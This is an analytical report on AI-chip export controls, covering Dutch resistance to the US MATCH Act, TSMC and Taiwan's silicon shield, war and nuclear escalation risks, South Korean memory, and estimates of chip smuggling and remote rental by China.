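The Dutch government objects to a US bill that would dictate Dutch export policy. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the government was focusing on preventing the bill from passing (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The European Commission also wants Congress to drop it.

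The softer rule on servicing did not satisfy the Dutch. Sjoerdsma confirmed on 4 December that their position was unchanged and that they would consider how to resist the law's application if it passed, according to tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Amuse on X reports that the Dutch would ask the Trump administration not to enforce it. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. An EU law forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, but many companies left Iran in 2018 anyway because they feared losing access to the American market.

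ASML's sales explain some of the resistance. Press reports give China's share in 2025 as either 29.1 or 33 per cent. The lower number is its share of ASML's total net sales. The higher one probably covers only new machines and leaves out servicing. On the lower figure, China paid ASML

0.291 × €32.7 billion ≈ €9.5 billion

ASML expects China to account for about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. The aktiencheck.de article *ASML Aktie* (2026) gives total sales for the year as €44–45 billion, which puts sales to China at about €9 billion. Sales to China have therefore barely fallen, and China's share has shrunk because other customers are buying more.

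Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15 per cent and operating income by 16–17 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That revenue loss would be several times the usual estimate of servicing revenue in China, $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, so his figure presumably includes lost machine sales. ASML might recover some of the loss, because it expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed what it can make.

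Dassen also argues that new restrictions would make China develop competing machines faster. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of China's chipmaking equipment market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. This fits Dassen's argument, but Beijing had decided to replace foreign equipment long before the MATCH Act. Chinese plants still prefer ASML's machines when they can get them, so a ban would mainly remove their reason to hesitate before switching to Chinese ones.

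The bill could also harm industries unrelated to AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it would need more immersion machines to expand production. The White House has reportedly asked Congress to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. That limit would be difficult to apply because a plant can use the same machine for both kinds of chip, with more exposures for the advanced ones.

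John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, answers that the Netherlands and the United States have the same security interest. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that he told a Dutch newspaper Beijing will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. His committee found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, complains that American toolmakers are losing Chinese customers to allied rivals.

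The sponsors are right that the current rules are uneven, and a rule that stops only American engineers from repairing machines does little to slow Chinese chipmaking. Their case is weaker on fairness to allies, because Washington let Nvidia sell H200s to China for part of 2026 while asking ASML to stop selling older machines there, a point Jetten can raise with Trump in Miami.

### Japan's position between Washington and Beijing

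Japan has as much reason as the Netherlands to worry about the bill, but its government does not appear to have taken a public position on it. Tokyo Electron made 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first quarter of 2026, down from 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2024, according to Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*. Japan's five largest toolmakers' combined sales in China fell in the last financial year for the first time. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, blames the decline on Japan's own export controls, but the Japanese report it cites attributes the decline to Beijing's support for domestic suppliers.

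Japan is in a separate dispute with China. In November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's armed forces could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. Beijing has since tightened its rules on exports of dual-use goods to Japan. In June 2026 it put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said that aiming such rules at Japan alone was contrary to international practice (Jiji Press, *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*).

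China then turned to chipmaking chemicals. Since 8 September, Chinese importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to lay thin films on chips, have had to pay deposits of up to 99.2 per cent. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* that Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure gas that chip plants need. China's official reason was unfair pricing. The measure raises costs for any Chinese plant that cannot find another supplier, so Beijing was apparently willing to accept some harm to its own chip industry.

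These disputes may explain Tokyo's silence. Supporting the MATCH Act would give Beijing another reason to retaliate, while opposing it would annoy the ally whose help Japan would need in a war over Taiwan. An American law would let Japan tighten its controls while telling Beijing that it had no choice, though Beijing might retaliate anyway. IO+ reports that under Chinese decrees from 2026, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it drops a contract because of another country's sanctions. Beijing could therefore penalise Tokyo Electron and ASML for obeying American law.

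### How long China could manage without ASML

China has prepared for a ban on new machines. It bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and by one estimate its plants now have at least 340, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stored enough machines for three years of expansion.

AI chips need surprisingly few of these machines. Take SemiAnalysis' upper estimate of 20,000 wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips, and suppose that each wafer needs 35 passes through an immersion machine and that one machine completes 4,000 passes a day, or 120,000 a month:

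20,000 × 35 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 6 machines

Even if this rough estimate is five times too low, AI processors would occupy fewer than a tenth of China's DUV machines. The memory used with them needs more of the machines, but a sales ban would still mostly affect ordinary chips and future growth.

Servicing is harder to stockpile. Lasers wear out, and a machine that drifts by a few nanometres can no longer line up repeated exposures. IO+ reports that yields would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Plants that make AI chips would be affected first, because their method leaves the least room for error. They could probably delay the decline by taking parts and engineers from plants that make simpler chips, such as those for cars, and the Chinese government would allow this if it wanted AI chips badly enough.

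A complete ban on servicing could also help China learn to make its own machines. A lithography veteran using the pseudonym Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. The December compromise reduces this risk if the Commerce Department approves enough repairs to keep ASML's engineers employed in China.

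China has begun to produce its own DUV machines, in an effort led by the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna. CNews, a Russian technology site, cites a report that China plans to build five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first buyers. Chinese plants have added at least 170 foreign machines in about three years, or nearly 60 a year. The planned output for 2027 would replace about a third of that yearly number if the machines were as fast and reliable as ASML's, but there is little public evidence that they are. In April 2026, *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, an article in Tom's Hardware, noted that nobody had confirmed the use of an earlier Chinese scanner in production.

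China is much further from making its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. China would still need to make the machines in quantity. Until then, the refusal to sell it EUV machines probably limits Chinese AI more than any further restriction on DUV could, because it forces Chinese plants to rely on repeated exposures and accept low yields.

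The Dutch could best slow China's production of AI chips further by stopping upgrades and parts for the few plants that make advanced processors and memory. This would leave most of ASML's Chinese business alone. Amuse on X imagines Jetten offering something similar in Miami, in return for continued licences to supply older factories. Trump could accept that today, but he might not be able to if the MATCH Act passes, because it requires allied rules to have the same practical effect as American ones.

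## Taiwan and South Korea: the makers of chips and memory

ASML sells its EUV machines mostly to chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make AI processors, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung use them to make the memory that sits beside those processors. Both places have a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force, and the two Koreas never signed a peace treaty after their war of 1950–53. A war in either place could cut off the supply of AI chips, and a war over Taiwan could bring the United States and China into direct combat.

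### TSMC's position

Estimates of TSMC's market share depend on what analysts count. ANI's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) reports that TSMC had almost 70 per cent of contract chipmaking in 2025. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, forecasts only 44 per cent for 2026, because his firm, IDC, defines the market much more broadly. TSMC's share is larger in AI, where it makes almost all the processors and does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging.

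Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer generation, but it no longer corresponds to any measurement on the chip. Intel and Samsung brought 2-nanometre chips to market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* found that TSMC was the only contract manufacturer with competitive volume in the leading generations. TSMC's target for its 3-nanometre process alone is 165,000 wafers a month, while China's SMIC can process about 60,000 a month across all its advanced processes, which are older.

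TSMC is building abroad, largely under American pressure. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, raised the company's planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion, in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The money is for 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Trump said at a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December that the total was $365 billion, but TSMC confirmed the lower figure to AFP, according to the news agency's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment* (2026).

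The second Arizona plant should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and TSMC's second Japanese plant in 2028, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News in October 2026. The newspaper also reported that TSMC plans to open 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six elsewhere. If the plants were all the same size, Taiwan would get

13 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 70 per cent

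of the new capacity. The world's dependence on the island will therefore shrink slowly. A crash programme after a war would not be much faster, since Wei says that it takes more than five years to develop a new technology, prepare the plants and reach high volume.

### What Taiwan restricts

Taiwan restricts what its companies sell to China. In June 2025 it added Huawei, SMIC and some of their subsidiaries to its list of buyers for which exporters need a permit to sell controlled goods (Nusca, *Taiwan moves to restrict China tech*, 2025). The update covered 601 entities (MLex, *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list*, 2025). American rules had already stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020, which limited the effect of the change on TSMC.

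The larger gap is in the law on smuggling. Taiwanese companies assemble most of the world's AI servers, but in October 2026 sending AI chips to China without permission was still not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to charge smugglers with other offences. In the Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its controlled list, which would make such shipments a criminal offence, but he gave no date. Taiwan also promised closer alignment with American controls in its 2026 trade agreement with Washington. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reports that this includes bringing local rules into line with the foreign direct product rule.

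Taiwan also limits the technology TSMC can use abroad. Under Article 22 of its amended Industrial Innovation Act, overseas plants must use technology at least one generation behind the best in Taiwan, according to TechSpot. *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that officials later considered a gap of two generations. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14, the generation after 2-nanometre, in 2028. A one-generation rule would then allow 2-nanometre production in Arizona, but a two-generation rule would delay it, possibly by years, until A14 had a successor.

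These rules leave the government wide discretion. TSMC will soon have two flagship processes, one for phones and one for high-power AI chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* points out that officials have yet to decide which counts as the most advanced. When TSMC announced its bigger Arizona plan in July, the cabinet promised to keep the best technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026)) but did not try to stop the investment. An outright refusal was always unlikely because Taiwan depends on American weapons.

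### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

The best-known failure of the chip controls happened at TSMC. A Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, ordered a processor that appeared to be its own. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die that TSMC had made. The die matched Sophgo's order. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

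Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design and that most of them probably went to Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Huawei's later 910C combines two such dies and has about 0.8 times the calculating power of an Nvidia H100. Three million dies could therefore provide at most

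3,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.8 = 1.2 million H100-equivalents

Huawei's entire output for 2026 is about 880,000 processors, according to Epoch AI's figures. The true gain was smaller, because some dies fail during packaging and Huawei used others singly in the 910B. Even so, Huawei may have gained more than a year's worth of processors through one customer's false paperwork. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights was still finding TSMC's dies in the 910C a year after the discovery, alongside older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

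American law allows a fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* cites an April 2025 Reuters report that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, though officials had not yet taken any action. In the third quarter of 2026, $1 billion was about two days of TSMC's revenue. Losing access to American tools and customers would hurt the company more than such a fine.

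A manufacturer can measure a chip's power from its design but cannot tell from the design who will end up with the chip. Washington no longer relies on the manufacturer's own checks. Since 19 November 2026, TSMC has had to presume that advanced chips from most Chinese designers fall under the controls, whatever their measured power. It has halted these designers' orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they get an American licence, and is examining their shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes (The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*). Some of the designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until that day.

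The new rule applies to chip plants and packaging firms worldwide. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a designer headquartered in Taiwan or one of certain allied countries can qualify as "authorized", while an Israeli designer needs individual approval. A rule like this would probably have caught Sophgo's order, but it would miss a designer in a trusted country that secretly worked for Huawei, unless TSMC checked the company's owners closely.

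### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese believe these plants protect them. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. The argument is that China would wreck its own economy by attacking the source of its chips, and that the United States would have to defend a place it cannot do without.

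China could not expect to capture a working TSMC, because the plants need a constant supply of foreign chemicals, spare parts and software, and many of the engineers might flee. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely. Some people in China have talked about seizing the company anyway. Chen Wenling, chief economist of a government-linked Chinese think tank, said in 2022 that China must take TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. She was not speaking for the government.

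The economic losses would be enormous. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated what each scenario would do to output in the first year.

| | War over Taiwan | Blockade without war |
|---|---|---|
| World | −10.2% (about $10 trillion) | −5% |
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.2% |
| China | −16.7% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.7% | −3.3% |

Losses this large give Beijing a strong reason for restraint, but much of the loss would come from sanctions and the collapse of China's trade with rich countries, which China would suffer even if Taiwan made no chips. A large expected loss also doesn't always deter an invasion. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though its leaders knew that sanctions would follow.

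Critics of the chip controls think they weaken whatever protection the chips provide. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued that China has less to lose from the destruction of TSMC once it can no longer buy TSMC's best chips, while the United States has as much to lose as ever. The figures for 2026 show the incentive he has in mind. Nvidia's output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s and Huawei's to 0.88 million, a ratio of 26 to 1. If a war left Nvidia with a tenth of its output and did not affect Huawei's, the ratio would fall to

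2.3 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 2.6

The gap would stay wider if Huawei had run out of foreign memory by then, and the United States would keep the data centres it had already built. But a Chinese leader who cared mainly about relative power in AI could see some advantage in a war that stopped everyone's supply.

If Beijing came to believe that American AI would soon be good enough to disarm China or make Taiwan impossible to take, it might prefer to fight before that happened. States have started wars for this kind of reason. An American lead in AI would strengthen this motive whether or not export controls caused the lead.

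Beijing shows little sign of thinking this way yet. It has turned down American AI chips that it could legally have bought, which would be odd if it expected to lose everything in an AI race within a few years. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 permits force if Taiwan secedes, if something happens that would bring secession about, or if peaceful unification becomes impossible. It does not mention technology. The large Chinese exercises of 1996 and 2022 were also about politics. The first took place in the weeks before a Taiwanese presidential election, and the second after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023 William Burns, then the director of the CIA, said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to do so.

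Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that semiconductors would neither cause China to invade Taiwan nor stop it from invading. That seems about right as a description of Beijing's thinking. Chips probably make a marginal difference, and the controls are likely to have only a small effect on China's willingness to fight, which they could reduce.

The shield may matter more in Washington, whose commitment to Taiwan is deliberately vague. During his 2024 campaign, Trump complained that Taiwan had taken America's chip business and should pay for its own defence. In September 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the United States make half the chips it needs. He argued that this would make it easier to help Taiwan, because America could not get chips out of a war zone. Taiwan's vice-premier rejected the proposal. Many Taiwanese fear that a United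 States with enough plants in Arizona would be less willing to fight. Nobody can know before a crisis whether they or Lutnick are right.

In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told Xi that the United States "does not support Taiwan independence", according to Chinese state media cited by Kang. American presidents have said this for decades. Beijing has been pressing Washington to say that it "opposes" independence, a stronger wording that Taiwan would take as a sign that its main protector was backing away.

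### How a war over Taiwan could become nuclear

China might blockade Taiwan before invading. *Lights Out?* (2025), a CSIS report based on 26 war games of a blockade, found that energy was Taiwan's weakest point. The island imports nearly all its fuel, generates almost half its electricity from natural gas, and stores only enough gas for about ten days. Chip plants need uninterrupted power, so China could halt TSMC's production without striking any buildings. Larger fuel stocks would give diplomats more time, and Taiwan can build them up without other countries' permission.

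*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham for CSIS, is the most detailed public study of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They ran a wargame of the invasion 24 times, varying the assumptions. In most games Taiwan, the United States and Japan stopped China from conquering the island, but the United States usually lost two aircraft carriers and hundreds of aircraft within about three weeks. The players could not use nuclear weapons.

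The same three researchers added nuclear weapons for *Confronting Armageddon* (2024) and ran 15 games. The Chinese teams felt the greatest pressure to use them when their invasion was failing and defeat might threaten the Communist Party's rule. Three games ended in nuclear exchanges that would have killed hundreds of millions of people. That share is not an estimate of the real odds, because the researchers designed the games to explore nuclear use and the players had nothing real to lose. American diplomacy did more than nuclear threats to keep the Chinese teams from using nuclear weapons, which suggests that a US president who was winning the war would need to offer Beijing a tolerable way out. In a 2022 CNAS game, the Chinese team set off a nuclear weapon near Hawaii as a warning.

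A war could also become nuclear by mistake. China's DF-26 missile has a range of about 4,000 kilometres, can hit ships or the American base on Guam, and can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American commanders would want to destroy its launchers to protect their ships. Beijing might take the loss of many launchers as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, and would then be under pressure to fire its remaining missiles before they were destroyed too.

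Military AI makes this mistake more likely. Finding mobile launchers is hard, and software that combines satellite pictures, radar and intercepted signals would help a great deal. But it could detect a truck carrying a missile and only rarely identify the type of warhead. The better the software worked, the faster American forces would destroy China's nuclear missiles along with the conventional ones. The US defence secretary could bar automated systems from putting DF-26 launchers on a target list without a decision at the highest level. China could help by keeping its nuclear launchers apart from its conventional ones, though it may like the ambiguity because it makes Americans hesitate.

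AI could also fail before any fighting began. The PLA has held several large exercises around Taiwan since 2022, and Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has called such exercises rehearsals. A prediction system trained on the record would have many examples of exercises and none of an invasion, so it might classify a real attack as another exercise. Engineers could make the system more sensitive, but then it would raise false alarms, and a false alarm might prompt the United States to send forces that Beijing would read as preparation for war.

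Once the fighting started, both sides would have a strong reason to let drones act alone. Each would jam the other's radio links, and a drone that needs a human's permission to fire can't fire once it loses contact. In 2024 Paparo described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft, an "unmanned hellscape" that would hold off an invasion for about a month while other forces arrived. A war over Taiwan is therefore the most likely setting for large numbers of American and Chinese autonomous weapons to fight each other.

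### South Korea and high-bandwidth memory

South Korea's importance for AI comes from high-bandwidth memory. A stack consists of eight or twelve thin memory chips, one on top of another, with thousands of tiny vertical connections running through them. The stack sends data over a very wide connection. An ordinary memory module for a desktop computer sends 64 bits at a time. Each stack in Nvidia's H200 sends 1,024, at about 6.25 billion times a second, and there are 8 bits in a byte:

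1,024 × 6.25 ÷ 8 = 800 gigabytes per second

The H200 has six stacks, which together supply 4,800 gigabytes per second. For each word or part of a word that a language model writes, the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H200 could read the 140-gigabyte model that a PLA laboratory wanted to run 34 times a second. Reading it once from a single desktop memory module, at about 51 gigabytes per second, would take nearly three seconds, however fast the processor was.

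In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the market for this memory, Samsung 33 per cent and the American company Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15, so the two South Korean companies' combined share rose from 79 to 83 per cent.

The American controls of December 2024 define the banned memory by dividing a stack's speed by its area. Any stack that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre needs a licence to go to China. A stack in the H200 covers roughly 110 square millimetres:

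800 ÷ 110 ≈ 7.3

Every stack of high-bandwidth memory in production at the time exceeded the limit set by the US ban on sales to China. The foreign direct product rule extends the ban to South Korean factories, so Samsung and SK Hynix had to obey it although South Korea had passed no such law. Samsung had more to lose than SK Hynix, because Chinese customers reportedly bought about 30 per cent of its high-bandwidth memory in the first half of 2024.

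The ban covers memory stacks sold on their own. If a manufacturer has already packaged the memory with a processor, the rules for processors apply. For part of 2026, a Chinese company could therefore get a licence for an H200 with six modern stacks attached, but had almost no chance of getting one of those stacks by itself. This makes sense if the aim is to stop Huawei from building its own chips, but less sense if the aim is to limit China's computing power.

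### Seoul between its ally and its market

Samsung and SK Hynix also have large plants in China. Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes ordinary memory in Wuxi and storage chips in Dalian. These plants make a large share of each company's simpler chips, though not finished AI memory, and they need American machines and parts.

From 2023 the United States gave the plants in China open-ended permission to import American equipment. At the end of 2025 it replaced this with annual licences for the two South Korean companies and for TSMC's plant in Nanjing, according to Reuters' *Washington Grants TSMC Annual Approval for U.S. Chipmaking Tool Shipments to China* (2026). Production continued, but Washington can now ask for something in return each year. A company deciding whether to modernise a plant needs to plan five or ten years ahead, so with only annual licences the plants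 may gradually become outdated even if every application is approved.

South Korea relies for its defence on the United States, which stations 28,500 troops there, but for years it sold more chips to China than to any other country. Beijing has shown that it will use economic ties to put pressure on Seoul. When South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system in 2016, China restricted tourism and drove a South Korean retailer out of the country. After China banned Micron from important infrastructure in 2023, American officials reportedly asked Seoul to make sure that South Korean companies did not take Micron's customers. The South Korean government replied that this was for the companies to decide.

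President Lee Jae-myung said in Washington in August 2025 that South Korea could no longer depend on the United States for security and on China for its economy. He made a state visit to Beijing in January 2026. South Korea has been more active on military AI, co-founding the REAIM summits and hosting the one in 2024.

South Korea has less control over who buys its advanced memory than its market share suggests. It cannot sell this memory to China while the American rule stands, and withholding it from American companies would hurt its best customers and its ally. It has more control over whether its engineers take their knowledge to Chinese competitors. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the leak of memory technology to China's CXMT. Preventing such transfers is also in South Korea's commercial interest, so it is probably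 the easiest thing for Washington to ask for.

Seoul has avoided saying what it would do in a war over Taiwan. The United States might want to use its bases in South Korea, China might attack them in response, and North Korea might see an opportunity while American forces were busy elsewhere. Samsung's biggest memory complex is in Pyeongtaek, the same city as Camp Humphreys, the largest American base overseas. A war that stopped production at TSMC could therefore also stop much of the world's production of AI memory, which new processor plants in Arizona would not replace.

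## Malaysia, Singapore, the Gulf states and others that host or pass on chips

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips can still get their computing power in two ways. A buyer in a permitted country can order the chips and pass them on to the company, which is called diversion. Or the company's engineers in Shanghai can rent chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet. Diversion breaks American law, but most renting was legal until November 2026. Malaysia and Singapore matter because much of this business runs through them, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia because they are building very large data centres with American approval.

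### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The paper simulates two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, order large numbers of chips from server makers and send some of them to China. The paper also reports 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock on offer implied about 100,000 H100s, though sellers may exaggerate.

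Epoch AI used two methods to estimate that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that total down for false allegations and up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000.

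The supply-side result depends heavily on how much smuggling comes to light. Suppose investigators and reporters have found 200,000 H100-equivalents that really reached China. If they find 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total is

200,000 ÷ 0.8 = 250,000

If they find only 10 per cent, it is 2 million. Epoch AI treats both rates as possible and takes 25 per cent as its middle value, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion, but chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch than tax evaders. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and both were unproven when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. One concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The other concerns employees of the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

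ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers moved 312,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. The Supermicro indictment alone raised that estimate by 30 per cent, from 240,000. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How much computing power China rents

Renting chips is much simpler than smuggling them. *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained the use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips without importing any. A company in Jakarta operates them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. It also found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations had sought restricted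 American technology through foreign cloud services.

Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment thinks they mostly prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

ChinaTalk estimates that China could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely, more than it had from smuggling, legal imports or its own factories. It added up known projects, the most important being a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor, and allowed for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) starts with the world's supply of about 20 million H100-equivalents and subtracts the chips that owners do not rent out and those reserved for leading American developers. This leaves about 9 million as an upper limit on what China could be renting. Reported Chinese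 rentals add up to about 670,000, which King thinks is near the truth if the reports are accurate.

| Estimate | What it measures | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggling in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggling in 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | Smuggling up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
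| ChinaTalk | Renting | 1.03 million H100-equivalents | 600,000–1.8 million |
| King | Renting | None | 670,000–9 million |

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's figures imply a higher share already:

1.03 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 37 per cent

Cloud companies could settle the matter by publishing how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, but none of the big American ones would give ChinaTalk a figure.

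Chinese companies can probably make good use of chips rented abroad to train large models. ChinaTalk doubts this on the grounds that signals take too long to travel between China and a foreign data centre. But training requires the chips to exchange data constantly with one another, and chips in the same building can do that at full speed wherever the engineers are. Alibaba and ByteDance appear to train their most advanced models in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

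### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road, which has state investors, created a unit in Singapore. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, reports that it soon spent about $2 billion on Nvidia's chips. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 of them, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia had found servers for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves

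136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

unaccounted for. They may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site that nobody checked. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

Megaspeed could have broken American rules even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates (BIS, 2026), so whether Megaspeed needed one could depend on who owns it. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has ties to China. An older rule also requires a licence if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

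The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and agents from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* takes this chronology from the two departments' joint statement of 16 November 2026. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang, but said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

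Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*. On 12 November it said it had hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance with export rules. But it did not disclose how many chips it owns or what BIS had examined, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports. A complete count with serial numbers would show whether the 50,000 chips are missing, but not who had been using the others.

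### The American rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released a rule on remote access on the same day as the joint statement. It applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, such as one in Germany that a company wants to sell Nvidia servers to.

The seller must first find out who will use the servers. The rule covers companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or any of 24 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the seller must look beyond the data centre's direct customers. If a German firm rents the servers to train a model for a Chinese company, the Chinese company also counts as a user.

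The next step is to work out how much computing power those companies will get. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide them with more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of chip power. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

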